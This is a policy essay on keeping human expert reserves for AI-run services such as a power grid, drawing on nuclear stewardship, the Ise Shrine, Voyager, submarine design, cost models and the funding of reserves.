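The weapons programme is no longer short of work or money. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the regular weapons budget for fiscal 2026 at $20.38 billion, with another $3.89 billion from a separate law, most of it for the same year. NNSA has asked for $27.44 billion for fiscal 2027, which is 35% more than the regular 2026 budget but only about 13% more than the total with the extra money included. In 1999 the plan was to spend about $4.5 billion a year, not adjusted for inflation, on a programme that produced far less.

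Most of this money pays for factories and warheads. The budget line closest to a knowledge reserve covers weapons research, experiments and assessment. It received $3.31 billion in regular funding for 2026, and NNSA has requested $4.57 billion for 2027. NNSA requested no money for its academic programmes, which received $100 million in 2026, although a Senate committee's bill would authorise some.

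Contractors employ about 59,000 people across the eight sites, according to GAO, while the Department of Energy (2025) puts the number at about 65,500. The two may count different groups, and neither figure shows how many people could design a warhead. GAO found that NNSA had never fully assessed what its scientific workforce would need over the next 20 years. When NNSA asked its sites, their answers added up to an extra $1.2 billion a year for staff alone, more than it had expected to add for staff, equipment and buildings together. Officials distrusted the figures, with some reason, because the laboratories had understood the question differently. They left the analysis unfinished and published a plan for buildings. NNSA has since told GAO how it intends to respond.

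Even a programme this large can stop abruptly. During the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, NNSA furloughed 80% of its federal staff, who oversee the contractors, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48*.

### A shrine that carpenters rebuild every twenty years

The oldest case is the Ise Shrine in central Japan. Since 690, carpenters have periodically built a new copy of its main buildings on an empty plot next to the old ones, then taken the old ones down. The sixty-second rebuilding ended in 2013, and the next is due in 2033. Other craftspeople remake about 1,600 treasures, including swords and textiles.

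If the Ise crew shrank by 8% a year, as the operator's did in the earlier example, only 19% would still be there for the next rebuilding twenty years later. The method works despite this gap because the work of each cycle takes about eight years, and because many of the carpenters build and repair other wooden shrines in between. Someone who joins at 25 can return as a master at 45 and as an adviser at 65. The previous building stands next door during the work, so the carpenters can measure anything the drawings leave out.

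The rebuilding nonetheless stopped for more than 120 years. Imperial taxes had paid for it until they dried up in the civil wars of the fifteenth century. The Inner Shrine went without a rebuilding from 1462 to 1585, and the Outer Shrine from 1434 to 1563. Buddhist nuns collected the donations that restarted it, and the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi later contributed. By then no carpenter who had taken part was alive, and the old buildings, which were thatched and had posts set straight into the ground, would have rotted. The rebuilders had written descriptions going back to 804, and carpenters elsewhere had never stopped building in wood. They succeeded, though historians believe some details of the layout and decoration changed.

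So people can revive a lapsed skill from records after a century, if a closely related trade is still practised. For grid operators, that trade might be the work of dispatchers in a less automated country, if any remain. The shrine's builders could also tolerate small errors, such as a slightly different ornament, whereas a grid operator's error can black out a region.

### Craftspeople with a stipend

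Japan also pays individuals to keep up their skills and train successors. Under a 1950 law, strengthened in 1954, the government designates leading practitioners of traditional crafts and performing arts, whom the public calls Living National Treasures. Each receives 2 million yen a year, roughly $13,000. The budget has long covered at most 116 people, so the stipends cost less than $2 million a year in total.

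Nobody could live on this stipend. The holders earn their living by selling work or performing, and the title lets them charge more. The stipend therefore supports a skill that already has customers, however few. Most holders are elderly, and a designation ends when the last holder dies. In 1955 the government named six makers of the paper stencils used to dye kimonos, each a specialist in one way of cutting or reinforcing them. In 1993 it also recognised an association of makers, so that the designation no longer depended on the survival of individual makers.

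A stipend of this kind would do little for the electricity operator, because nobody will pay extra for electricity dispatched by hand. It could still work for retired dispatchers, who already have pensions and might teach a few days a month for a modest fee.

### The Voyager team

NASA launched the two Voyager spacecraft in 1977 to visit the outer planets, and both are still sending data from interstellar space. Several hundred people once worked on the mission. About a dozen now fly both craft, at a cost of several million dollars a year, using computers and code from the 1970s. Many of the original engineers have died, and some of their paperwork has been lost.

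In November 2023 Voyager 1 began sending a meaningless repeating pattern. The team suspected the computer that packages data for transmission, and in March 2024 sent a command that prompted it to try different sequences in its software. The reply included a copy of the computer's whole memory. By comparing this with a copy from before the fault, engineers found that a single failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the memory, including some essential code. No free space elsewhere was large enough to hold that code, so they split it among several places and corrected every reference to the old addresses. They had no duplicate spacecraft on which to test the fix. A signal took 22.5 hours each way, so after sending the first piece on 18 April they waited two days to learn that it had worked. By June all four working science instruments were returning data again.

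Getting readable data back from Voyager 1 took five months, which was acceptable because nobody depends on the spacecraft. The operator's region could not wait that long. The repair is still good evidence for keeping both old snapshots and people who can interpret them, since a newcomer could not have made sense of the saved copy of the memory. The same small team also made a mistake in July 2023, when it sent Voyager 2 a faulty command that turned the antenna away from Earth, and it lost contact for about two weeks.

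### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy is the closest case to an AI-run sector, because it gave up a human skill when a better machine arrived. Navigators used to find a ship's position by celestial navigation, measuring the height of stars with a sextant and comparing it with printed tables. Satellite navigation is far more accurate and takes little effort. The Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in 1998, and other Navy training later dropped it too.

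The Navy then grew worried that an enemy could jam the satellite signals or attack the computers that use them. It resumed teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators in 2011 and brought the subject back at the Naval Academy in 2015, after 17 years. Recovery was easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it and helped with the course, and government astronomers had kept publishing the tables every year.

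The restored course at the Academy lasted only about three hours. That is enough time to explain the method, but hardly enough to learn to fix a position on a rolling deck under cloud. Teaching can resume long before officers regain the skill, so an audit that counted officers taught would not show how many could use the method at sea.

### What the survivors share

| Reserve | How long | People | Who pays | How people use the skill | What went wrong |
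|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead stewardship | 34 years without a test | About 59,000 contractor staff, with designers a small part | US government | Yearly assessments, experiments, design work | Ageing staff, lapsed design practice, no budget of its own for test readiness |
| Ise Shrine | Over 1,300 years, with a long gap | Probably around a hundred carpenters at the busiest time | Taxes, then rulers, now donations and the shrine's funds | A full rebuilding every 20 years | No rebuilding for more than 120 years |
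| Craft holders | Since 1955 | At most 116 | Customers, with a government stipend | Making and performing for the public | Skills that depend on a few old people |
| Voyager | 49 years | About a dozen | NASA | Flying the spacecraft daily | Missing documents, a faulty command in 2023 |
| Celestial navigation | Taught until 1998 and again since 2015 | Roughly 1,000 students a year at the Academy | US Navy | A short course, some practice at sea | A 17-year gap |

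In the cases that lasted without a break, people use the skill to produce something that somebody wants now. The laboratories must give the president an assessment every year, the Voyager team has a spacecraft to keep working, and the craftspeople have buyers. Skills kept only as a backup did worse. The Navy dropped celestial navigation, and within the weapons programme, where the same agency controlled the money for both, stewardship grew while test readiness lost its separate budget. That is discouraging for the operator's cadre, which would also be a backup. A parallel team that writes a schedule every day would help a little, but only if someone uses the schedule, for example to challenge the AI's costs.

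The reserves that restarted could draw on outsiders who had kept a related skill, as at Ise and in the Navy. This suggests that operators should not all automate in the same way at the same time, though no single operator can arrange that.

Teachers and learners also overlap in every case that went well. The overlap is planned at Ise, but it was partly luck at the weapons laboratories in the 1990s, where enough older designers had not yet retired when hiring resumed.

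These patterns come from a biased sample. Reserves that lasted or were revived have histories and press offices, while those that failed leave fewer records. The loss of the Byzantine navy's recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, is a rare failure that people still remember, largely because the weapon's victims wrote about it. If 1,000 reserves each had a 2% chance of ending in any year, about half would be gone after 34 years, and one or two would be left after 320. A historian who studied only those survivors would find shared traits, such as ritual or devoted staff, and might credit these for a survival that was mostly chance. Some failed reserves probably had regular practice and overlapping generations too. A fair study would list reserves at their founding and follow all of them, but nobody appears to have done one. This bias affects the contrast between stewardship and test readiness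 less, because both are on record, including the one that did worse.

### How an AI-run sector differs

The object that people had to understand stayed almost the same in all five cases. At Ise, the aim is to keep the shrine the same. The stars shift so slowly that a navigator trained in 1990 could have gone back to work in 2015 with a new almanac. Voyager's hardware changes only when something breaks, and its software only when the team rewrites it. Warheads age over decades, and the physics inside them doesn't change. By contrast, an AI whose supplier retrained it every month would have gone through 408 versions in the 34 years since the last American nuclear test.

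People also made all of these objects or worked out the methods, and could once explain them. The weapons laboratories are preserving an explanation that human designers had. If an AI invented the operator's methods, the cadre might have no earlier explanation to preserve and would have to produce the first one.

Another reason the Navy's case is misleadingly easy is that satellite navigation doesn't change the sea, so a crew that switches it off faces the same task as its predecessors. A power grid changes to suit the AI that runs it, so the old dispatching skills might no longer work.

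American warheads are beginning to change faster as well. NNSA is running seven modernisation programmes at once, including at least one for a new warhead, and uses AI in some of its modelling. Designers will have to understand new devices, still without a nuclear test, while the staff who should be teaching are busy with production. How well they cope will be more informative for an AI-run sector than their record with old warheads.

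## What does a reserve cost, and when is it worth paying for?

In 2005 the US Navy had to choose between keeping a skill it did not currently need and rebuilding it later. It commissioned a study that estimated the cost of each option.

### Keeping or rebuilding submarine designers

Design work on the Navy's Virginia-class submarines was winding down, and for the first time since nuclear submarines arrived, there was no new submarine to design. The next design would probably start in 2014, take 15 years and need about 35 million hours of work. RAND, a policy research organisation, modelled what would happen if the two shipyards able to do it, Electric Boat and Newport News, kept only the designers they had work for during the gap, and what would happen if they kept more.

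| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the next submarine if the yard keeps no extra designers | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra people during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Gap and new design together, with extra people | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| New design without extra people | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |

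Keeping designers cost 10% less than rebuilding the workforce at one yard and 36% less at the other. Rebuilding is expensive because the yard pays for severance, recruitment and training, and because inexperienced designers work slowly. RAND also assumed that each 1% of delay adds 1% to the cost of the design. At Electric Boat, though, each extra designer beyond 800 cost more than he or she saved, and keeping more than about 1,400 would have cost more than keeping nobody extra.

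The Navy was fairly sure it would need another submarine, but the same figures show how likely a new design had to be for the reserve to be worth paying for. At Electric Boat, spending $600 million on extra staff cut the later design bill by about $1 billion, so keeping them saved money on average if the chance of a new design was above roughly 60%. At Newport News the threshold was about 30%. Both thresholds count only labour costs. They leave out the harm from a late submarine and the risk that a shrunken yard could not rebuild at all, because RAND assumed it always could. However, the shipyards supplied the workforce data and would have received the money.

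The cheapest plan was to start the new design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, which cut the total to $2.9 billion at either yard. The designers would have had real work during the gap, but the submarine might have been out of date by launch. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a short account of the study, warn that a yard that keeps surplus designers must find them work that maintains their skills. Related work may not be enough, since both shipyards told RAND that designers who spend more than a year supporting existing submarines begin to lose their proficiency in designing new ones.

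Britain also had a gap between the Vanguard class of missile submarines and the Astute class of attack submarines that followed. During that gap, the Ministry of Defence gave too little attention to keeping designers and let its own expertise decline. By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the ministry to retain a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen whenever demand fell, and to collaborate with other countries.

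The gap was only one cause of the overrun. In a 2011 review of the programme's lessons, RAND also blamed the ministry for handing responsibilities to a contractor that was not ready for them, for expecting design software to save labour, and for cutting its own presence at the shipyard to four people. The contract set aside about 5% for contingencies, compared with the usual 10 to 15% for a project this complex. RAND criticised the ministry for failing to foresee the loss of skill or to allow time and money to rebuild it, but did not conclude that the ministry should have avoided the gap.

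Letting a skill lapse can make sense for an organisation that budgets for rebuilding it and has time to wait. A navy can usually run its old submarines for a few more years while it rebuilds the skill, but a region cannot wait years for a working electricity grid. The grid's operator also doesn't know whether it will ever need its experts, so it has to weigh a known yearly cost against a loss that may never happen.

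### The break-even rule

Suppose a reserve costs $C$ a year. In any year there is a probability $p$ of an interruption that calls for it, and a chance $s$ that the reserve then works. If it works, it saves the region $T$ years of incapacity, each of which would have cost $L$. The expected benefit is $p \times s \times T \times L$ a year, so the reserve pays if

$$p > \frac{C}{s\,T\,L}$$

The operator needs 56 experts to keep 40 in post while it trains replacements. At an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, they cost $16.8 million a year. RAND's figures for the submarine designers imply about $200,000 a person in 2006 prices, or a little over $300,000 today, so the assumption is reasonable. Training new experts from scratch takes five years. If the existing cadre needs six months to take over fully, it saves 4.5 years. We assume that each year of incapacity costs the region $1 billion.

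If the reserve is certain to work, the threshold is $16.8 million divided by $4.5 billion, or about 0.37% a year, so the cadre would be worth paying for if the operator expected to need it more often than about once in 270 years. If the reserve works only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 0.75% a year, or once in 134 years.

These thresholds are low, and one long interruption of a new technology in 134 years seems plausible. But the operator has no good way to check whether the real probability is that high. Thirty years without a long interruption would rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 10% a year. Ruling out 0.37% would take around 800 such years. Twenty operators could accumulate those in 40 years, but only if their AIs were unrelated, and most of the original dispatchers would be dead by then.

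### Which assumption matters most

In the formula, doubling the cost or halving any one of the other three inputs doubles the threshold, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Plausible range | Threshold across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, $C$ | $16.8 million | $12 million to $23.4 million | 0.27% to 0.52% |
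| Chance that it works, $s$ | 1 | 1 down to 0.25 | 0.37% to 1.5% |
| Years saved, $T$ | 4.5 | 4.5 down to 0.25 | 0.37% to 6.7% |
| Loss per year, $L$ | $1 billion | $10 billion down to $100 million | 0.037% to 3.7% |

The lowest cost covers 40 experts and no spares, and the highest also includes the salaries of the 22 recruits in training. Whichever the operator chooses, it can look up the cost in its accounts.

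The loss per year matters most because it could vary a hundredfold. Suppose the region uses 6,000 megawatts on average and loses $10,000 for every megawatt-hour it needs but doesn't get. A total blackout would then cost $60 million an hour, and the assumed $1 billion a year would equal about 17 hours of blackout. If a grid without experts stayed on but burned more fuel, the loss might be only $100 million, and the cadre would be worth its cost only if the operator expected to need it at least once in about 27 years. If the region was without power for a week in total, the loss would be about $10 billion, and needing the cadre once in 2,700 years would justify its cost. An operator should therefore study what its grid would do without either the AI or the experts before it debates what to pay the experts.

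The figure of 4.5 years saved holds only if the AI is unavailable for the whole time that new experts would be training. If the supplier can repair it in three months, the cadre saves three months at most and is worth its cost only if such interruptions happen at least about once every 15 years. A cadre is therefore much easier to justify for long interruptions than for short ones. Gan and Gan find something similar in their model of an organisation that depends on an automated checker. They compare persistent interruptions with less persistent ones, keeping the checker unavailable 20% of the time in both cases. When interruptions are persistent, the organisation starts investing in human skill once it bears 3.4% of the harm from errors, compared with 6.1% otherwise.

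### What practice costs in lost output

The $16.8 million leaves out a cost that doesn't appear on any payslip. When the experts practise on the real grid, they do work that the AI would have done better. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that faces this choice. While the AI is working, the worker's output is

$$a + \delta h\,(k - a),$$

where $a$ is the AI's capability, $k$ is the worker's skill on the same scale, $h$ is how far the firm keeps the worker involved, and $\delta$ is how strongly that involvement affects the result. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, any involvement lowers output. In a model with only one period, the firm would stop involving every such worker. With a second period, it may accept the loss now because the worker will be more useful if the AI fails later.

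That motive weakens quickly as the AI becomes more reliable. With Singh and colleagues' illustrative values, the firm doesn't maintain any workers' skills if it expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time in the second period. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this decision if it fails equally often. Even when the firm invests, it aims only for the level of skill that makes a worker an adequate substitute. That level would be too low for a cadre that also has to teach recruits and explain an unfamiliar grid.

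Suppose the operator's region spends $2 billion a year on fuel, and dispatchers working by hand use 2% more fuel than the AI. If they run the grid 13% of the time, about the share of a full-time job that American reactor operators must work, the extra fuel costs $5.2 million a year. This raises the cost of the reserve by almost a third and the threshold to 0.49%. If the AI improves until the gap is 6%, the extra fuel costs $15.6 million, nearly as much as the salaries. The cost of practice on the real system therefore rises as the AI gets better, even if the number of experts and their hours stay the same.

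The operator can avoid most of this by moving the practice to a simulator or having a parallel team write schedules that nobody uses. The practice would then be somewhat less realistic, and the operator would still have to pay the experts for hours that produce nothing. Each expert might also cost more than $300,000. In the model of Singh and colleagues, workers value a job that builds skills other employers will pay for. Few employers will pay for dispatching by hand, so the operator may have to offer higher salaries to attract good engineers.

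### Losses that cannot be undone

The break-even rule averages over possible outcomes as if the operator could reverse its choice next year. The operator can always disband a cadre, but it may not be able to rebuild one. Keeping the cadre therefore has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. An expected-value calculation that ignores option value will tend to favour letting the skill go.

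Suppose engineers will know in ten years whether AIs of this kind have a deep flaw, and the chance that they do is 2%. The yearly probability of a long interruption is 10% if they have the flaw and 0.05% if they don't. The average is about 0.25%, below the 0.37% threshold, so under the rule the operator should disband the cadre now. Keeping it for the ten years would cost about $56 million more than the expected benefit over that time.

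If the flaw turns out to exist, however, the cadre will be worth about $433 million a year after paying its salaries. An operator that had disbanded its cadre would have to go without that benefit until it had trained another. If that takes five years, the missed benefit is about $2.2 billion. Multiplied by the 2% chance, that is $43 million, which is less than the $56 million, so the operator should still disband. If the skill cannot be recovered, the missed benefit over the following 30 years is $13 billion. The 2% chance of missing it is then worth $260 million, and the operator should keep the cadre. With these numbers, keeping it pays if rebuilding would take longer than about six and a half years. (The sums ignore interest, which would favour disbanding, and the fact that interruptions would last longer if nobody could be trained, which would favour keeping.)

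The rule can also overvalue reserves when a loss of capacity is hard or impossible to reverse. If incapacity would last 50 years, the threshold falls to about 0.03%, and if it would be permanent, any reserve seems worth any price. Option value is a better guide because it depends on what the operator expects to learn and by when. If the ten years pass and nobody has investigated the flaw, the argument for waiting will be just as strong, and the operator could keep paying for the reserve indefinitely without ever making a decision.

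A smaller reserve may be enough to keep the choice open. Suppose six experts who can teach would shorten the recovery by two years. They would cost $1.8 million a year, so they pay for themselves if the yearly probability is above 0.09%. The other 50 experts cost $15 million a year and save a further 2.5 years, so they pay for themselves only above 0.6%. An operator that puts the probability at 0.3% should keep the six and let the rest go, even though the full cadre nearly pays for itself. As before, a few resignations could end so small a reserve.

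Another approach is to set a minimum standard and find the cheapest way to meet it. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker is unavailable. For an organisation that bears all the harm from its mistakes, the requirement adds no cost with their two weaker checkers, because the organisation would have kept that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the organisation's total cost of errors and upkeep. These figures are illustrative, but a regulator might find such a standard easier to defend than an estimate of a one-in-270-years event.

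### Could something other than people do the job?

A second AI from a different supplier would probably cost less than 56 salaries and could take over within minutes. It would protect against a supplier's bankruptcy or a fault in one supplier's model. Suppose the operator expects a 0.6% chance of a long interruption each year, and a second AI would cover half of these cases. The remaining 0.3% is below the threshold of 0.37%, so the operator no longer needs the full cadre. But a second AI fails when the cause affects both systems, for example because they were trained on the same faulty data or because a government has suspended AI control of power grids. It also fails when the two give conflicting answers and nobody can tell which is right. Even when it works, the region still depends on a system it doesn't understand.

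The operator could instead use a simpler system that its engineers can follow, such as conventional scheduling software with fixed rules. If running the grid this way all the time used 2% more fuel, it would cost an extra $40 million a year, more than double the cost of the cadre. Keeping the simpler system on standby is cheaper, but somebody who understands it has to keep it up to date, and like the old manual procedures, it fails once demand outgrows it.

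For some services, the best reserve may be the ability to pause work. A tax office that no longer trusted its AI could postpone audits for a year while it trained new auditors, though it would lose some revenue. Pausing does not work for services people need continuously, such as electricity, and it becomes more expensive as the backlog grows. The tax office could not stop collecting taxes for a year if the government relied on the money to pay pensions. Each service should therefore work out, task by task, what can wait, and keep experts only for the tasks that cannot.

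The strongest alternative to a standing cadre is relearning the work with an AI tutor when the need arises. This costs almost nothing until then, and the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish experiment at least did not detectably harm students. If tutors cut the training time from five years to two and a half, a cadre that is ready in six months saves only two years, and the threshold rises from 0.37% to 0.84%. If they cut it to one year, the cadre saves six months, the threshold rises to 3.4%, and few operators could justify 56 experts.

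Nobody has shown that an AI tutor can shorten the training of grid experts by that much. RAND found that around 10% of the technical skills in submarine design take ten years on the job to develop, and a tutor may do little to speed that up. Even with an excellent tutor, the region would still have to manage for months before the first recruits are ready.

Relearning also fails if the interruption makes the tutor unavailable, or if people have the same reasons to distrust the tutor as they do the AI that runs the grid. Without up-to-date records, the tutor could teach how grids work in general but not how this one does. And if no expert is left, the recruits can't tell when the tutor is wrong. A core of six teachers would cover some of these weaknesses, because they could check the tutor's lessons against the real grid beforehand and correct them as the grid changed.

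## Why are reserves allowed to decay, and what prevents it?

Six experts who can teach would cost the electricity operator $1.8 million a year, a small fraction of the $2 billion its region spends on fuel. Even reserves this cheap can disappear. In 2011 California stopped maintaining its emergency medical reserve to save at most $5.8 million a year, and nine years later its hospitals were rationing masks. Some reserves decay because people forget what they were for or never see the benefit, and others because an organisation has calculated that the reserve isn't worth its cost.

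### Better checkers, weaker staff

Even careful managers can let a reserve decay. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best automated checker has the staff least able to cope when the checker first fails. This happens although its managers know that unused skill fades and have no motive to be careless, since they bear all the harm from the errors they miss.

This happens because the evidence from people and from the checker adds up, and beyond a certain point each extra piece of evidence helps less. If $K$ is the staff's skill and $G$ is the strength of the checker, the share of errors caught is

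$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + G} - 1.645\right).$$

The 0.25 represents the evidence available to people without specialist training, the 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%, and $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a percentage. $G$ is 2.25 for the weakest checker, 16 for the best, and zero for a checker that has failed. The table applies the formula to an organisation that raises its staff's skill from 1 to 2.

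| Checker | Errors caught at skill 1 | Errors caught at skill 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
| Weakest, working | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| Best, working | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

Averaged over working and failed periods, the extra skill catches about 10 more errors in every 100 with the weakest checker and 3 more with the best. The skill costs the same either way, so the organisation with the best checker buys less, settling at a skill of 0.48, compared with 5.12 with the weakest. It still pays for a little training after it has stopped routine practice, because the first hours of training cost less than taking work away from the machine.

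Managers who let staff skills decay are not obviously wrong. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%, although during interruptions the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. But the long-run figures depend on errors being equally common at all times. If a cold snap both disabled the AI and strained the grid, errors would be more frequent just when staff were least able to catch them, and managers who had assumed a steady rate would have kept too little skill.

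The result also holds only if people add something while the checker is working. If they mattered only when it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The result can also reverse when detection is poor and the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With a medium-strength checker, an organisation that bears all the harm keeps a skill of 2.46 and catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails. One that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 and catches 23%, because it still pays the full cost of training while other people get most of the benefit. The electricity operator is probably in this position, since households and businesses would suffer most from a blackout.

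### Voters who reward relief

If private organisations keep too small a reserve, governments could pay for the rest, but politicians also have reasons to neglect it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters in American counties with the votes those counties cast in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness.

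The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election but only 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of the 2004 preparedness money went to firefighting grants that had more to do with terrorism than with natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. They compared damage in the same counties over time, so the estimate depends on how well they separated the effect of spending from the tendency of a bad spell to be followed by a milder one. It is also an average for a small programme, and the return would probably fall if the government spent much more.

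Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters behave like this, and most of them apply to a standing cadre. Relief is often paid to individuals, whereas preparedness protects everybody a little. Its benefits may come after the politician who funded it has left office. Voters also can't see the disasters it prevents. A minister who funded 56 grid experts for 20 uneventful years would have no visible benefit to show voters for the expense.

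The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), gives some evidence that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators typically think. Both findings could be right, because people may want preparedness without noticing whether anyone has provided it.

### How long people remember

An interruption bad enough to frighten people might persuade them to pay for a reserve, at least for a while. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, which included seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest river or stream. In the next 25 years, the height fell back to roughly its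 earlier level. The researchers conclude that memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

The evidence for forgetting is suggestive at best. The rise after a flood was larger in the control area than along the Vltava, the river being studied, which is odd if the experience of flooding caused it. The share of new settlements inside flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. People might also have remembered the floods and decided that having water every day was worth a flood once in several generations. An operator could make the same choice about an AI that saves fuel every day and fails once in 50 years.

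The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague, where the three researchers work, gives a modern parallel: after Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen again, and Hurricane Katrina devastated the city 40 years later. If reserves follow this pattern, a cadre founded after a long interruption would be in most danger 25 to 50 years later, once the people who lived through the interruption had retired. Many AI-run sectors would have no such event to remember. Fanta and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need to repeat an experience, preferably every year, to remember it properly. This is a reason for the operator to hold its drills every year and in public, in addition to the practice they provide.

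### California's mobile hospitals

California built its medical reserve because it feared avian flu. The California Department of Finance (2006) argued in its proposal that the preparations would also help in later catastrophes, which "will certainly occur". It asked for two mobile hospitals, 3.7 million courses of antiviral drugs and 7,183 ventilators. The state ended up with three 200-bed hospitals, 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. Good Morning America puts the cost at $200 million.

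California's mobile hospitals cost $18.3 million, plus $1.7 million a year to keep ready, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. By 2011 the state had a $26 billion deficit and had never used them. An opinion article, Los Angeles Times' *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011), objected when legislators of both parties agreed to remove the maintenance money, and argued for keeping the hospitals working for at least another year while the state weighed the costs and benefits. The whole saving, including the stockpile, was no more than $5.8 million in a budget of $129 billion, or 45 cents in every $10,000, according to a newspaper investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020).

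Upkeep is easy to cut because the state already owns the equipment, so nothing seems to be lost at first. California gave ventilators and other equipment to local hospitals and health agencies without any money to maintain them, and the masks expired. It did not restore the programme when it later had a surplus of more than $6 billion, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2020). The budget deficit explains why the reserve ended when it did, but not why it stayed ended. A crisis can end a reserve, and better finances may not bring it back. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a budget crisis each year, and each crisis has an even chance of ending a reserve for good, only about 36% of reserves will be left after 20 years, even if every government between crises supports them.

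The cut may have done less harm than it seems. Thompson reports in *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals* that the state spent nearly $200 million during the pandemic on alternate care sites that gave little help, because ordinary hospitals could expand much further than planners expected. The state also made little use of five mobile hospitals it got from the federal government. The masks were probably the greater loss. The equivalent for the electricity operator would be buying an excellent simulator and then cutting its experts' hours on it.

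California expanded its stockpile enormously during the pandemic but has since begun cutting again. By late 2024 it had reduced funding for protective equipment by a third, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*. This cut was easier to defend because the state held 26 million more masks than the 90-day supply its guideline recommends. In 2011, legislators apparently had no such figure for judging how much they could safely cut.

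### Rivals who keep no reserve

A firm that pays for a reserve has to compete with firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that sacrifice economic value to be evaded, because whoever evades them gains an advantage. Rohde adds that labour is among the most visible costs on a balance sheet, and investors reward a quick saving more reliably than spending on apprentices or spare capacity. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations also hesitate to restrain firms that replace people. Nobody seems to have measured how much business a firm loses by keeping its people able to work without AI.

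Better evidence supports one step in the argument, that customers struggle to tell skilled providers from unskilled ones once AI improves everybody's output. Bauer describes a study by Galdin and Silbert (2025) of an online labour market. Before language models, a well-written application helped predict whether a worker would complete the job, but afterwards it predicted almost nothing. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A firm with a real fallback would likewise struggle to charge for it.

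The electricity operator has no direct rivals in its region, but its regulator may compare its costs with those of other operators. If the others have disbanded their cadres, the $16.8 million a year it spends on its own will look like waste. The regulator could easily avoid this by leaving cadre costs out of the comparison.

### An endowment or a levy

The most direct protection against budget cuts is an endowment, because nobody has to vote for the money each year. The Crop Trust, an international organisation that has raised money since 2004 to conserve the world's crop varieties, invests its endowment and gives the returns to seed banks. Seeds die in storage unless staff regularly test and regrow them, so seed banks, like knowledge reserves, depend on unglamorous upkeep. The trust has supported them for two decades, but by the early 2020s it had raised well under half of its $850 million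 target, and the banks still needed yearly grants.

If the electricity operator could safely spend 4% of an endowment each year, it would need $420 million to pay for all 56 experts, or $45 million for the six teachers. It is hard to raise $420 million for an event that may never happen. Salaries could also grow faster than the investments. And an endowment protects its recipients from scrutiny as well as from budget cuts, so trustees might keep paying a cadre that had long since stopped learning about the AI, or spend the money on a related cause.

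Finland uses a levy instead. Consumers pay a small charge on electricity and fuels, about 0.013 euro cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, into a fund outside the state budget. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which dates from 1993, uses it to maintain stocks of fuel, grain and medical supplies. In the electricity operator's region, a charge of about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay for the full cadre, or $1.28 a year for a household that uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours.

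A levy raises money at once and grows with demand, but parliament can repeal or divert it with an ordinary law. Its purpose can also widen. The Finnish agency owns about a quarter of the company that runs the national grid, which may well be sensible but is very different from storing grain. Secure funding also did not prevent poor purchasing. In 2020 the agency paid millions of euros for face masks that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its director resigned.

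Levies are also hard to create. Campaigners in California gathered more than a million signatures for a tax on incomes above $5 million to pay for pandemic prevention. According to KFF Health News, the effort collapsed after a court convicted one of its main backers, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The campaigners dropped the measure in exchange for an expansion of the remit of an existing medical research programme, whose future funding was uncertain.

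### A body with its own taxes and elections

The Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and manage water levels, go further by setting their own taxes and holding their own elections. A national government that wants to spend more on schools therefore cannot take the money from the dikes. Some boards date from the thirteenth century and are much older than any endowment or levy described here.

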